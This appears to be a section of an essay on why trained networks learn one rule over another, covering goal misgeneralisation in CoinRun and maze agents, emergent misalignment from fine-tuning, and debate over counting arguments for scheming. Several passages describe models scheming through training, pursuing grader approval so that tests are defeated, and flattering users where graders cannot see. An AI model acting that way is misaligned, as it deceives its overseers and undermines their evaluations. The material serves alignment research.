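The two-parameter corridor network, which goes right with probability $\sigma(b + w\,c)$, can show both kinds of influence. Suppose the designers draw the starting values of $b$ and $w$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, always put the coin on the right, and train until $b + w\,c = 6$. If $c$ is 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, about half of the trained agents will tend to go left when the coin is on the left, and the rest will tend to go right.

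If they use 2 and −2, each update changes $w$ by twice as much as $b$, so $2b - w$ keeps its starting value, which we can call $q$. At the end of training,

$$b - 2w = -3.6 + 0.8\,q$$

This number determines what the agent does when the coin is on the left, and it is negative unless $q$ is above 4.5. About 98% of the trained agents will therefore tend to go left, towards the coin. We can predict the likely result before training starts with the second encoding, whereas with the first we can infer almost nothing about one run from another.

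Doubling the numbers makes the coin's direction easier for the network to pick up. In larger networks, a feature can be easy to pick up because it is large in the image, because it is present in the raw input and doesn't take several layers to compute, or because the network learned to represent it in earlier training.

Simplicity also matters, but it is hard to define. One useful definition counts a rule as simpler when more parameter settings produce it. In a machine with 20 on/off switches, a rule that depends on only five of them leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it, while a rule that needs all 20 in the right position has just one. A process that picked at random among the settings that produce either rule would almost always find the first. The simpler rule for a network in this sense is not always the shorter one in English. "Go right" is shorter than "go to the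 coin", but with the 2 and −2 encoding, the coin-seeking network needs smaller parameters.

A solution is more *stable* if small changes to its parameters barely reduce its reward. If a slightly worse version of a policy gets almost no reward, training may never reach that policy, even if the perfect version would get as much reward as any other policy.

The order of the data can matter because updates shrink as a network makes fewer mistakes. A network that learns early to find an object by its colour may soon have so little error left that the object's shape hardly affects later updates.

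Biologists call a genetic change *neutral* if it doesn't affect reproductive success. Neutral variants can still spread by chance, which is called *genetic drift*, and the probability that one eventually takes over equals its current share of the population. Drift is a fair comparison for the corridor network with the 1 and −1 encoding, where chance determines which of two equally rewarded dispositions is learned. Drift has no preferred direction, so it is a poor comparison for the 2 and −2 encoding, which pushes nearly every run the same way.

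A mutation that arises more often than its rivals is a closer parallel, but usefulness doesn't make a mutation arise more often, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would lower the loss fastest. A candidate that lowers the loss quickly at the start can therefore win over one that would have lowered it just as much in the end.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went to the gem, which suggests that colour is easier for such agents to learn than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

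The researchers noticed that the original test was uneven, because shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%. They drew new lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and training mazes.

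Each agent then faced the same 1,000 test mazes. Most remained competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem.

An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those grids. A yellow gem will stand out to an agent that relies on the red grid, but a green line won't, while an agent that relies on the green grid will pick out a green line but not a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the seed affects which grid an agent comes to rely on, and that this explains much of what had looked like a preference for colour or shape.

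They checked this with 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

That is a substantial share, but it leaves much unexplained. A pure green line and a pure yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that picks the line must also be responding to something else. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned the line's shape.

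A prediction that the agents would follow colour over shape would have been right for the red line but wrong for many agents with the green one. People would describe the candidates as "colour" and "shape", but the network's inputs aren't divided that way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained 20 such agents would have about a 4% chance of getting one like it. They caution that their findings may not apply to real images, which seldom contain pure colours.

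### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

A language model's training before fine-tuning can make some candidates much easier to learn than others. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a model on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this.

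The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Two solutions would fit these examples: a *narrow* one, giving bad medical advice only, and a *general* one, giving bad answers to everything. (Neither is what anyone would want from a deployed model, but the choice between them has the same structure as the choice between an intended trait and a proxy.)

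Getting the narrow solution proved difficult. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work, because the model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither solution well. The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

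They then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- *Efficiency.* They scaled the learned change in the parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. It still had the lower loss when each solution was at its best size.
- *Stability.* They replaced the learned change $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
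- *Removing the penalty.* They started from the narrow solution and continued training on the medical examples alone. The model went back to the general solution.

The networks that training found therefore did not have quite equal loss on the medical examples, although the two rules would have equal loss if a model could follow each of them perfectly. One of the researchers suggested in an online discussion that this is because a model with the narrow solution has to recognise that a question is medical, and its loss is high when it fails to do so.

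Suppose a model that gives bad answers only to medical questions assigns the desired bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 99 out of 100 medical questions, but doesn't recognise the last one as medical and assigns the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is $0.99 \times 0.105 + 0.01 \times 6.91 \approx 0.17$. A model that gives bad answers to everything with a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.11.

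Someone objected that language models can easily tell when a question is medical. Another participant replied that a model's loss can rise even if it classifies every question correctly. It might be only 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical and not dental, and hedging a little on many questions would raise the loss. This seems plausible, but the researchers offered their explanation as a hypothesis and hadn't tested it.

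Another commenter thought the higher loss was unsurprising, because the penalty had pulled the narrow model away from the best fit to the medical data. This weakens the comparison of losses, but it doesn't explain the last experiment, in which training without the penalty moved the model away from its narrow solution instead of improving it.

In a 2025 presentation of the work, Soligo and colleagues said that their measures lacked a strong theoretical basis and that they hadn't tested whether the measures could predict how a model would generalise. They also thought pretraining made the general solution more natural, but they hadn't run any pretraining experiments.

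Later work suggests that the "general" solution is less general than it sounds. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took models that had not yet been fine-tuned on harmful data and compared their internal activations on 822 test prompts with their average activations on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that had been further from the training data. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 without the fine-tuning. (These figures come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would presumably be worse.)

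Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half. They questioned a finding by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets change a model's activations in nearly the same direction. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

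In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to an even more superficial influence, a difference in response length. When they evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. Someone who had considered only whether the advice was harmful would not have listed length as a candidate.

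### Pretraining runs that differ only in their seed

If pretraining affects which solution fine-tuning finds, two models that look equally good after pretraining could generalise differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their starting parameters and data order. They compared good generalisation with poor generalisation, not an intended trait with a named proxy, so their study doesn't show what the models that generalised poorly learned instead.

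The models learned about 5,175 cities from facts such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without coordinates, so a model had to infer any map from these facts. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups.

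The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more, and 216 scored at or below the researchers' threshold for any real generalisation. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would hardly have helped to find those 15, because the best tenth by loss (27 models) contained only two of them. Testing the models on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning would not have helped either, because the median accuracy there was 0.89 and models that failed on mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded.

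Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed. But reusing the starting parameters from a good run may not produce another. Yang and Park combined the starting parameters of ten runs with one another's data orders and found that a good result depended on the pairing. A run's original score didn't predict how well either its parameters or its data order would do in a new combination.

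The difference seems to come from the maps the models had formed. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. The researchers also trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activations, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs did not help, even though it brought their predictions closer to that model's. So two models can give very similar answers before fine-tuning and still respond differently to it.

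Which rule a model follows can also change during a single pretraining run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. For example, the model might see "8 − 7", "1 + 1" and "192 − 189", then "68 − 60". Doing the arithmetic and continuing the sequence both fit the first three sums, but for the last one arithmetic gives 8 and the sequence gives 4.

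OLMo3-32B, a model whose developers released copies from throughout its pretraining, got 81% of these correct after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary tests was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found that a single further update barely changed the behaviour, so the swings weren't just step-to-step noise. Averaging the parameters of five copies reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

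The researchers also took copies of the model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, so it is risky to say what a fine-tuning dataset "teaches" without specifying the model.

Wen and colleagues suspect that simple and more general ways of solving a problem compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data affects which one wins. In a small preliminary experiment, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour either continuing the sequence or doing the arithmetic, and the model settled into the behaviour the data favoured. However, a copy that did well on one test often did badly on a similar one, so describing the whole model as switching between two states is too simple.

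### Whether selection alone supports a prediction

Some people try to predict what training will produce by considering only which candidates would score well. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises an argument of this kind from a report by Joe Carlsmith. The argument concerns *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to the argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them. There would therefore be "more" schemers than non-schemers that get a high reward so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

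Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of ways to fit those examples perfectly has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways give wrong answers to nearly every other sum. Yet the network did well on new sums. Researchers have rewarded failure on new data to find networks that fit their training data but fail on everything else. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks.

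The corridor shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Training covers nine of the 90 combinations of positions, so a deterministic policy can make either move in each of the other 81. This leaves $2^{81}$ policies, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. If they all start in cell 5 with the coin in cell 2, one in eight will reach the coin and one in 32 will reach the right-hand wall. The rest, about 84%, will go back and forth between two neighbouring cells. If every policy were equally likely, we should expect this behaviour rather than an agent that competently pursues either the coin or the wall.

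The result of a count also depends on what we count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a random line across a circle from edge to edge, the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how we choose the line. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, counting parameter settings in the two-parameter corridor network gives a different answer from counting tables of moves.

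Defenders of counting can give the candidates different weights. In the online debate about Belrose and Pope's essay, several people argued that simple rules should count for more because more parameter settings produce them, as in the example with the switches. A count weighted this way doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. Another participant asked what the counting still contributed, since the weights now determined the answer. That seems to me a fair criticism of the name "counting", but a weighted count could still predict well if we had good evidence for the weights.

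Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. In a reply to the essay, he compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Carlsmith agrees that evidence about Bob's tastes, or about the inductive biases of training, could quickly outweigh the number of options of each kind.

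Counting the rules that fit the training data is a reasonable starting point, but the experiments suggest that it won't help us much in predicting which one is learned. The 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line had the same candidates open to them whether the researchers later tested them with a red line or a green one, and counting those candidates would not have led us to look at the colour grids. In Yang and Park's study, copying a good model's internal activations improved a poor model's generalisation, although the fine-tuning examples, and therefore the rules that fitted them, stayed the same.

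Ranking the candidates predicts the result better when researchers can measure the ranking in the network. Soligo and colleagues found that one solution was more efficient and more stable than the other, and training returned to that solution. But they had to train both solutions before they could compare them, and people who had only a description of the data failed to predict the result.

Belrose and Pope also claim more than their evidence supports. They say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example shows that training tends to find real patterns instead of memorising, but a proxy such as going right can be a real pattern too.

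They respond to a similar worry when they discuss Fodor's frog. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet, not give it a goal with one precise content. This weaker requirement is sensible, but someone still has to find out which situations those are and whether the candidates behave differently in them.

In contrast, the participant in the earlier online discussion who brought up wolves with sniper rifles thinks selection arguments appeal to people because they seem to work without the details of training. He thinks any attempt to repair such an argument requires those details again. The experiments mostly support him, since their results depended on how colours were encoded, how the advice was formatted, how long the responses were and how far into pretraining fine-tuning began.

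He allows one exception. If we can see that the agents under selection vary in a trait, we can predict that selection will act on it without knowing what causes the variation. This helps when the trait affects the reward. When it doesn't, as with agents that rely on the red or the green grid to find a yellow line, we can tell from the variation that training can produce either kind, but not which kind the next run will produce.

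We also don't always need to follow training step by step. Li and colleagues predicted roughly where misalignment would spread using only the original model's activations. In Yang and Park's study, a simple test of the models' internal representations before fine-tuning selected a tenth of the models. That tenth included seven of the 15 best, while selecting by pretraining loss found only two. Both methods use information from inside the network rather than the score alone.

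Cold Takes describes a more demanding test for anyone who claims to understand these biases. They would first show that a model can recognise red, then describe a training procedure that rewards it for approaching red objects. Before running the procedure, they would predict that the model will approach purple objects instead, and then show that it does. Li and colleagues come fairly close to such an advance prediction, but they chose which layer of the network to report after seeing how well each one had done.

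## Asking what would have happened in a different test or a different training run

Suppose someone says of the trained corridor agent, "If the coin had been in cell 2, it would have gone there." This could mean that the agent we now have would walk left if we put the coin in cell 2. That is a *test counterfactual*, which changes the situation but keeps the trained network the same. It could also mean that training with the coin in cell 2 would have produced an agent that goes to cell 2. That is a *training counterfactual*, which is about a different network.

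If the trained agent simply goes right, the claim about the test is false and the claim about training is almost certainly true. The claim about the test can also be true when the claim about training is false. Suppose the second corridor team, whose program rewards reaching cell 10 and never checks where the coin is, uses the two-parameter network and encodes the coin's direction as 2 and −2. With the coin always in cell 10, training will usually produce a network that goes left when the coin is on its left, so this agent would go to a coin in cell 2. But if the coin had been in cell 2 throughout training, the program would still have rewarded reaching cell 10, and the trained agent would walk away from the coin.

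### Running past the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the CoinRun paper by Langosco and colleagues, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game. The agent starts at the left end of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that it could reach. It usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, although it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the result. (Unlike the corridor, a CoinRun level has height as well as length, so the agent can get past a coin without touching it.)

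The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested them all with the coin in random places. They counted how often an agent reached the end without the coin, and how often it died or got stuck. As the share of randomly placed coins rose, agents reached the end without the coin less often. One reader estimated from the published chart that a 2% share cut these failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and suggested that a few moved coins might teach an agent that going right isn't enough before it can do anything better.

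The two counterfactuals have opposite answers for the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It generally doesn't collect the coin when we move it in a test, but the researchers would probably have produced an agent that does if they had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication with a different learning algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes. An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit a coin on the way, so it earns some reward in the test. To check whether the agent was responding to the coin, the researchers made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by chance.

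They then varied the coin's position in training. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. This 20% measures how far the coin could move, not how often it moved, so it isn't comparable with the 2% in the original experiment. In most of these training levels, the coin would have been at least slightly short of the end. The researchers' video page, *coinrun videos*, has randomly chosen clips of both kinds of agent. Both dodge monsters, but the agent from the original training reaches the end without the coin and the episode eventually times out, while the agent from the varied training picks up the coin.

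### What a test can show about the trained agent

Moving the coin showed that the original agent had not learned to seek coins, but not what it had learned instead. It might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Both rules take it past the coin.

A later version of the CoinRun paper examines this by looking at the two parts of the agent separately. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to determine whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor does not use the critic's estimate.

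Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor had been pursuing high estimates, it would have stopped there or gone back. Instead, the agent kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases in which it reached it.

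So the actor had learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "get to the wall". Neither moving the coin nor running any number of ordinary levels could have revealed this difference. A test can distinguish between candidate traits only to the extent that they would make the agent act differently in it. Different parts of the same system can also learn different traits.

Within these limits, a test counterfactual is the right kind of evidence for what a particular agent learned. It doesn't explain why training produced that agent, even if every seed gives the same result.

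### What a different training run can show

A training counterfactual describes what the reward would have favoured if the two traits had led to different behaviour in training. In the corridor example, the reward program determines the answer even if nobody ever runs the new episodes, much as Fodor accepted that the holes in a filter determine what would happen to a green marble.

But this doesn't show that the actual run favoured coin-seeking. Suppose two corridor runs with different seeds produce one agent that seeks the coin and one that goes right. Both runs used the same reward program and layout, so the same things would have been true of both if the coin had moved. We therefore can't use the training counterfactual to work out which agent came from which run, or to explain why they differ.

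This matters to a developer when someone defends a model by describing what its training would have penalised. They might say, "If it had flattered users in a way that our graders could see, we would have marked it down." That may be true of the graders, but it doesn't show whether the model flatters users in ways the graders couldn't see, or in cases that never came up. To find out whether the model has learned to avoid flattery, we have to test it on cases where the flattering answer differs from the good one.

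### How different should the imagined training be?

We can't say what would have happened if the coin had been moved during training until we specify how it would have been moved. Putting it in cells 6 to 9 wouldn't have separated the two candidates. Removing it from some episodes wouldn't have either, because no agent would have earned any reward in those episodes. Hiding the coin was informative in CoinRun because it was used to test how an agent behaves, not to give agents different rewards.

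The share of moved coins matters too. For a version of the corridor that we can calculate exactly, suppose the designers train the two-parameter network on labelled moves instead of rewards, and enter the coin's direction as 1 and −1. In a share $e$ of the examples the coin is on the left and the correct move is left. Write $u = b + w$ for the network's tendency to go right when the coin is on the right, and $v = b - w$ for its tendency to go right when the coin is on the left. With very small steps, gradient descent changes them at rates proportional to

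$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2(1-e)\,\sigma(-u), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2e\,\sigma(v)$$

If $e = 0$, $v$ never changes, as before. Otherwise $v$ falls, slowly if $e$ is small. Suppose that training stops when $u$ reaches 6, so that the network goes right more than 99% of the time when the coin is on the right. The table shows how often it then goes left when the coin is on the left, for two different starting points:

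| Share of examples with the coin on the left | Starting from $b = 0$, $w = 0$ | Starting from $b = 1$, $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.2% | 59% | 21% |
| 1% | 79% | 63% |
| 2% | 88% | 83% |
| 10% | 98% | 98% |

In every row except the first, the training signal favours going to the coin over going right. A single distinguishing case is therefore enough to change what the signal would have favoured, but the behaviour training would have produced changes gradually and depends on the starting parameters. With a share of 0.2%, one of these networks would usually go towards a coin on its left and the other would usually go away from it.

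The seed can change what an agent learns even when the data stay the same, as with the agents that learned to find a yellow line. Comparing one run with a fixed coin and one run with a moved coin is therefore weak evidence that moving the coin caused the difference. A better test is to run each kind of training with many seeds and report how often each produces a coin-seeker. In reinforcement learning, moving the coin also changes the rest of the training data, because after the first update that differs, the agent makes different moves and so trains on different situations.

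A change that looks small may also introduce many distinguishing cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a simple game in which an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields are worth no points, but if a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them on 200-step episodes.

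Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful for nearly all of a short episode. In the longer test, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Only the episode length had changed, but the longer episodes included situations in which shields were useless.

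There seems to be no single correct amount by which the imagined training should differ from the real one, so it is useful to state the change. For example, someone could check the claim that if the coin had been in a random place in 2% of levels, with everything else in the training set up the same way, most seeds would have produced an agent that collects it. The claim "It was really trained to get the coin" can be checked only if it is just about what the reward program checks.

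### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals of this sort to define agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would have a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

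Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, these numbers would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left.

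Kenton and colleagues distinguish an intervention made before an agent settles on its policy, which the agent can take into account, from one made afterwards, which it can't. Suppose the mouse goes through many trials and learns only between them. It can adapt if someone moves the cheese in every trial, but not if someone moves it in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. The first case corresponds closely to the training counterfactual and the second to the test counterfactual.

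This distinction is why the definition doesn't count a thermostat alone as an agent. If we replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy no longer changes.

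Suppose we reverse the controls in the corridor, so that choosing "right" means moving one cell left. If we do this before training, the network will learn to choose "left" and will still reach the coin in cell 10. If we do it after training, a network that always chooses "right" will end up against the wall in cell 1, and so will one that chooses "right" whenever the coin is to its right. By this definition, the training process is an agent, but neither trained network is.

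The definition therefore doesn't separate going to the coin from going right. When we move the coin to cell 2 after training, a coin-seeking network makes different moves, but it applies the same rule to a different input. If the coin had been in cell 2 in every training episode, the process would have produced a network that goes to cell 2, which might have learned either "go to the coin" or "go left". So the training process can produce networks that go wherever the coin was during training, even if none of them would go to the coin after it was moved. A claim that "the system" pursues the coin could therefore be true of the training process but false of the network.

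Some trained networks can adapt without any change to their parameters, because they receive information about how well they are doing. The agent that learned to follow its partner around the coloured spheres received its past rewards as an input. In principle, it could have tried a different order when its rewards became negative, but it kept following. A network counts as an agent in this sense only if it uses such information to change what it does.

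The definition doesn't describe the trained network, but it helps to show what a training process is directed at. Some people worry that recommender systems learn to push users towards extreme opinions because users with such opinions are easier to predict. One proposal is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers would often fit such a model to data on past clicks. If people started to react to recommendations differently, that data would change, which would change the predictions and then the policy that training produces. The training process would still adapt to how recommendations influence people, so the proposal might not remove the incentive to influence them.

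The definition also helps with the CoinRun actor that went through the wall. In one of their examples, Kenton and colleagues model an actor as trying to do what its critic rates highly, and the critic as trying to predict the actual reward. The model describes how the two parts adapt to each other during training. It is consistent with what happened at the wall because the CoinRun agent didn't meet a wall it could pass through until training had ended and neither part could adapt.

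Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for finding agents by changing one thing at a time and checking whether a policy changes in response. Their proof that it works assumes that an agent chooses the best action in every situation in which it has to decide. If those situations include ones with the coin on the left, the proof assumes that training will produce a coin-seeker. The proof also assumes that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good policies, so it never switches between them for no reason. If situations with the coin on the left don't count, the choice between the two candidates depends on this order, which the proof doesn't specify.

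In real training, a different seed can switch the result from one candidate to the other without any change in their rewards. Someone who ran the algorithm on single training runs could mistake such a switch for adaptation. The algorithm's output also depends on which variables we include. If we list the agent's position but leave out the reward, the algorithm will classify position as valued for its own sake, and we might conclude that the process was directed at reaching cell 10.

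### Estimating the effect of removing training examples

Training counterfactuals can also be used to study which examples are responsible for something a model does, which researchers call *data attribution*. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the natural approach is to remove an example, train again and see what changes. Doing this for every example would take too much computation for a large model.

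*Influence functions* estimate the result without training again. They ask how the trained parameters would change if one example counted very slightly more or less, and extend the answer in a straight line to removing it altogether. Let $\nabla \ell(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, let $z'$ be a case we want to know about, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If there are $n$ examples, removing $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

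$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The approximation can be good even in a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit a single number to ten measurements by minimising the squared error, which gives their average. If the average is 5 and one measurement is 14, the approximation gives a drop of 9/10, to 4.1, when that measurement is removed. The true average of the other nine is 4.0.

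Neural networks, however, usually violate the assumptions that make the formula well defined, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), and the standard repairs change what it estimates, so that it no longer gives the effect of removing an example. The two-parameter corridor network shows one way the assumptions can fail. If the coin is always on the right and $c$ is 1, we can raise $b$ and lower $w$ by the same amount without changing the loss on any training example. The loss is flat in that direction, so $H^{-1}$ doesn't exist. But the network's position along that direction determines what it does when the coin is on its left.

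*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight. A more direct check is to remove a few examples and retrain. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution more efficient, includes an experiment of this kind with a small language model and 1,024 training sequences. The researchers chose 50 sequences at random and removed them one at a time. For each seed, the runs with and without a sequence had the same starting parameters and data order, and differed only in that one batch had seven sequences instead of eight, which is about as close as a training counterfactual can get to changing only one thing. The researchers then averaged the results over seeds.

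Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell us which of two coextensive traits training selected for. If two candidates have the same loss on every training example, their total losses stay equal when we remove or reweight examples. When we remove a corridor episode, we remove one in which the agent both touches the coin and reaches cell 10, and in each remaining episode it still does both or neither.

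Removing an example changes the updates, so it can still affect which candidate the network learns. But in the two-parameter network, how the designers encode the coin's direction determines whether an update also pushes the agent towards a coin on its left. The same examples could cause the network to follow the coin with one encoding and ignore it with another. An attribution method could correctly identify those examples as the cause in both cases, but no ranking of them would show that the encoding made the difference.

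Removal is more useful when the data contain some cases that distinguish the trait from the proxy. Suppose a CoinRun agent learned to seek coins from training that included levels with moved coins. Training without those levels would be close to the original experiment, so we would expect an agent that runs to the end. That result would be good evidence that the moved coins were responsible. We would have to remove those levels as a group, though. If there were hundreds of them, removing any one would probably change very little, and we might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

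If there are no distinguishing cases to remove, we have to make some. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting the responses that the model learns from. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the training text at a time. Rewriting and this benchmark both come closer to the experiments Sober had in mind, because they change a property and not just the number of examples that have it. In the corridor, the equivalent would be to keep an episode but put its coin in cell 2. The reward program would then give different rewards for touching the coin and for reaching cell 10, which deleting original episodes can't achieve.

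## Testing a model that reasons about how it is graded

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent had no information about why. A language model may be able to work out that someone is testing it, because its pretraining text describes benchmarks, reward models and how developers train systems like it. *Demand Characteristics: A Threat Model for Reward Seeking*, an online essay, compares such a model to a person who plays a guard in psychologist Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment after reading Zimbardo's published work.

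The proxy "do what the grader rewards" can be hard to distinguish from the intended trait, even with a test designed to separate them. Suppose a developer wants a model to write code in the style each user prefers, and the grader prefers that style in every training case. To find out whether the model learned to follow the user or the grader, she writes a test prompt in which the user wants one style and a note says that the grader rewards another. A model that serves the user will use the user's style. But a model that pursues the grader's approval might decide the note is a trap, conclude that the real grader rewards siding with the user, and write the same code.

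Moving the coin was informative because an agent that had learned "go right" would make the same moves wherever the coin was. But the behavior of a model that has learned "do what the grader rewards" depends on what it believes about the grader, and a sentence in a prompt may not change that belief as the tester intends.

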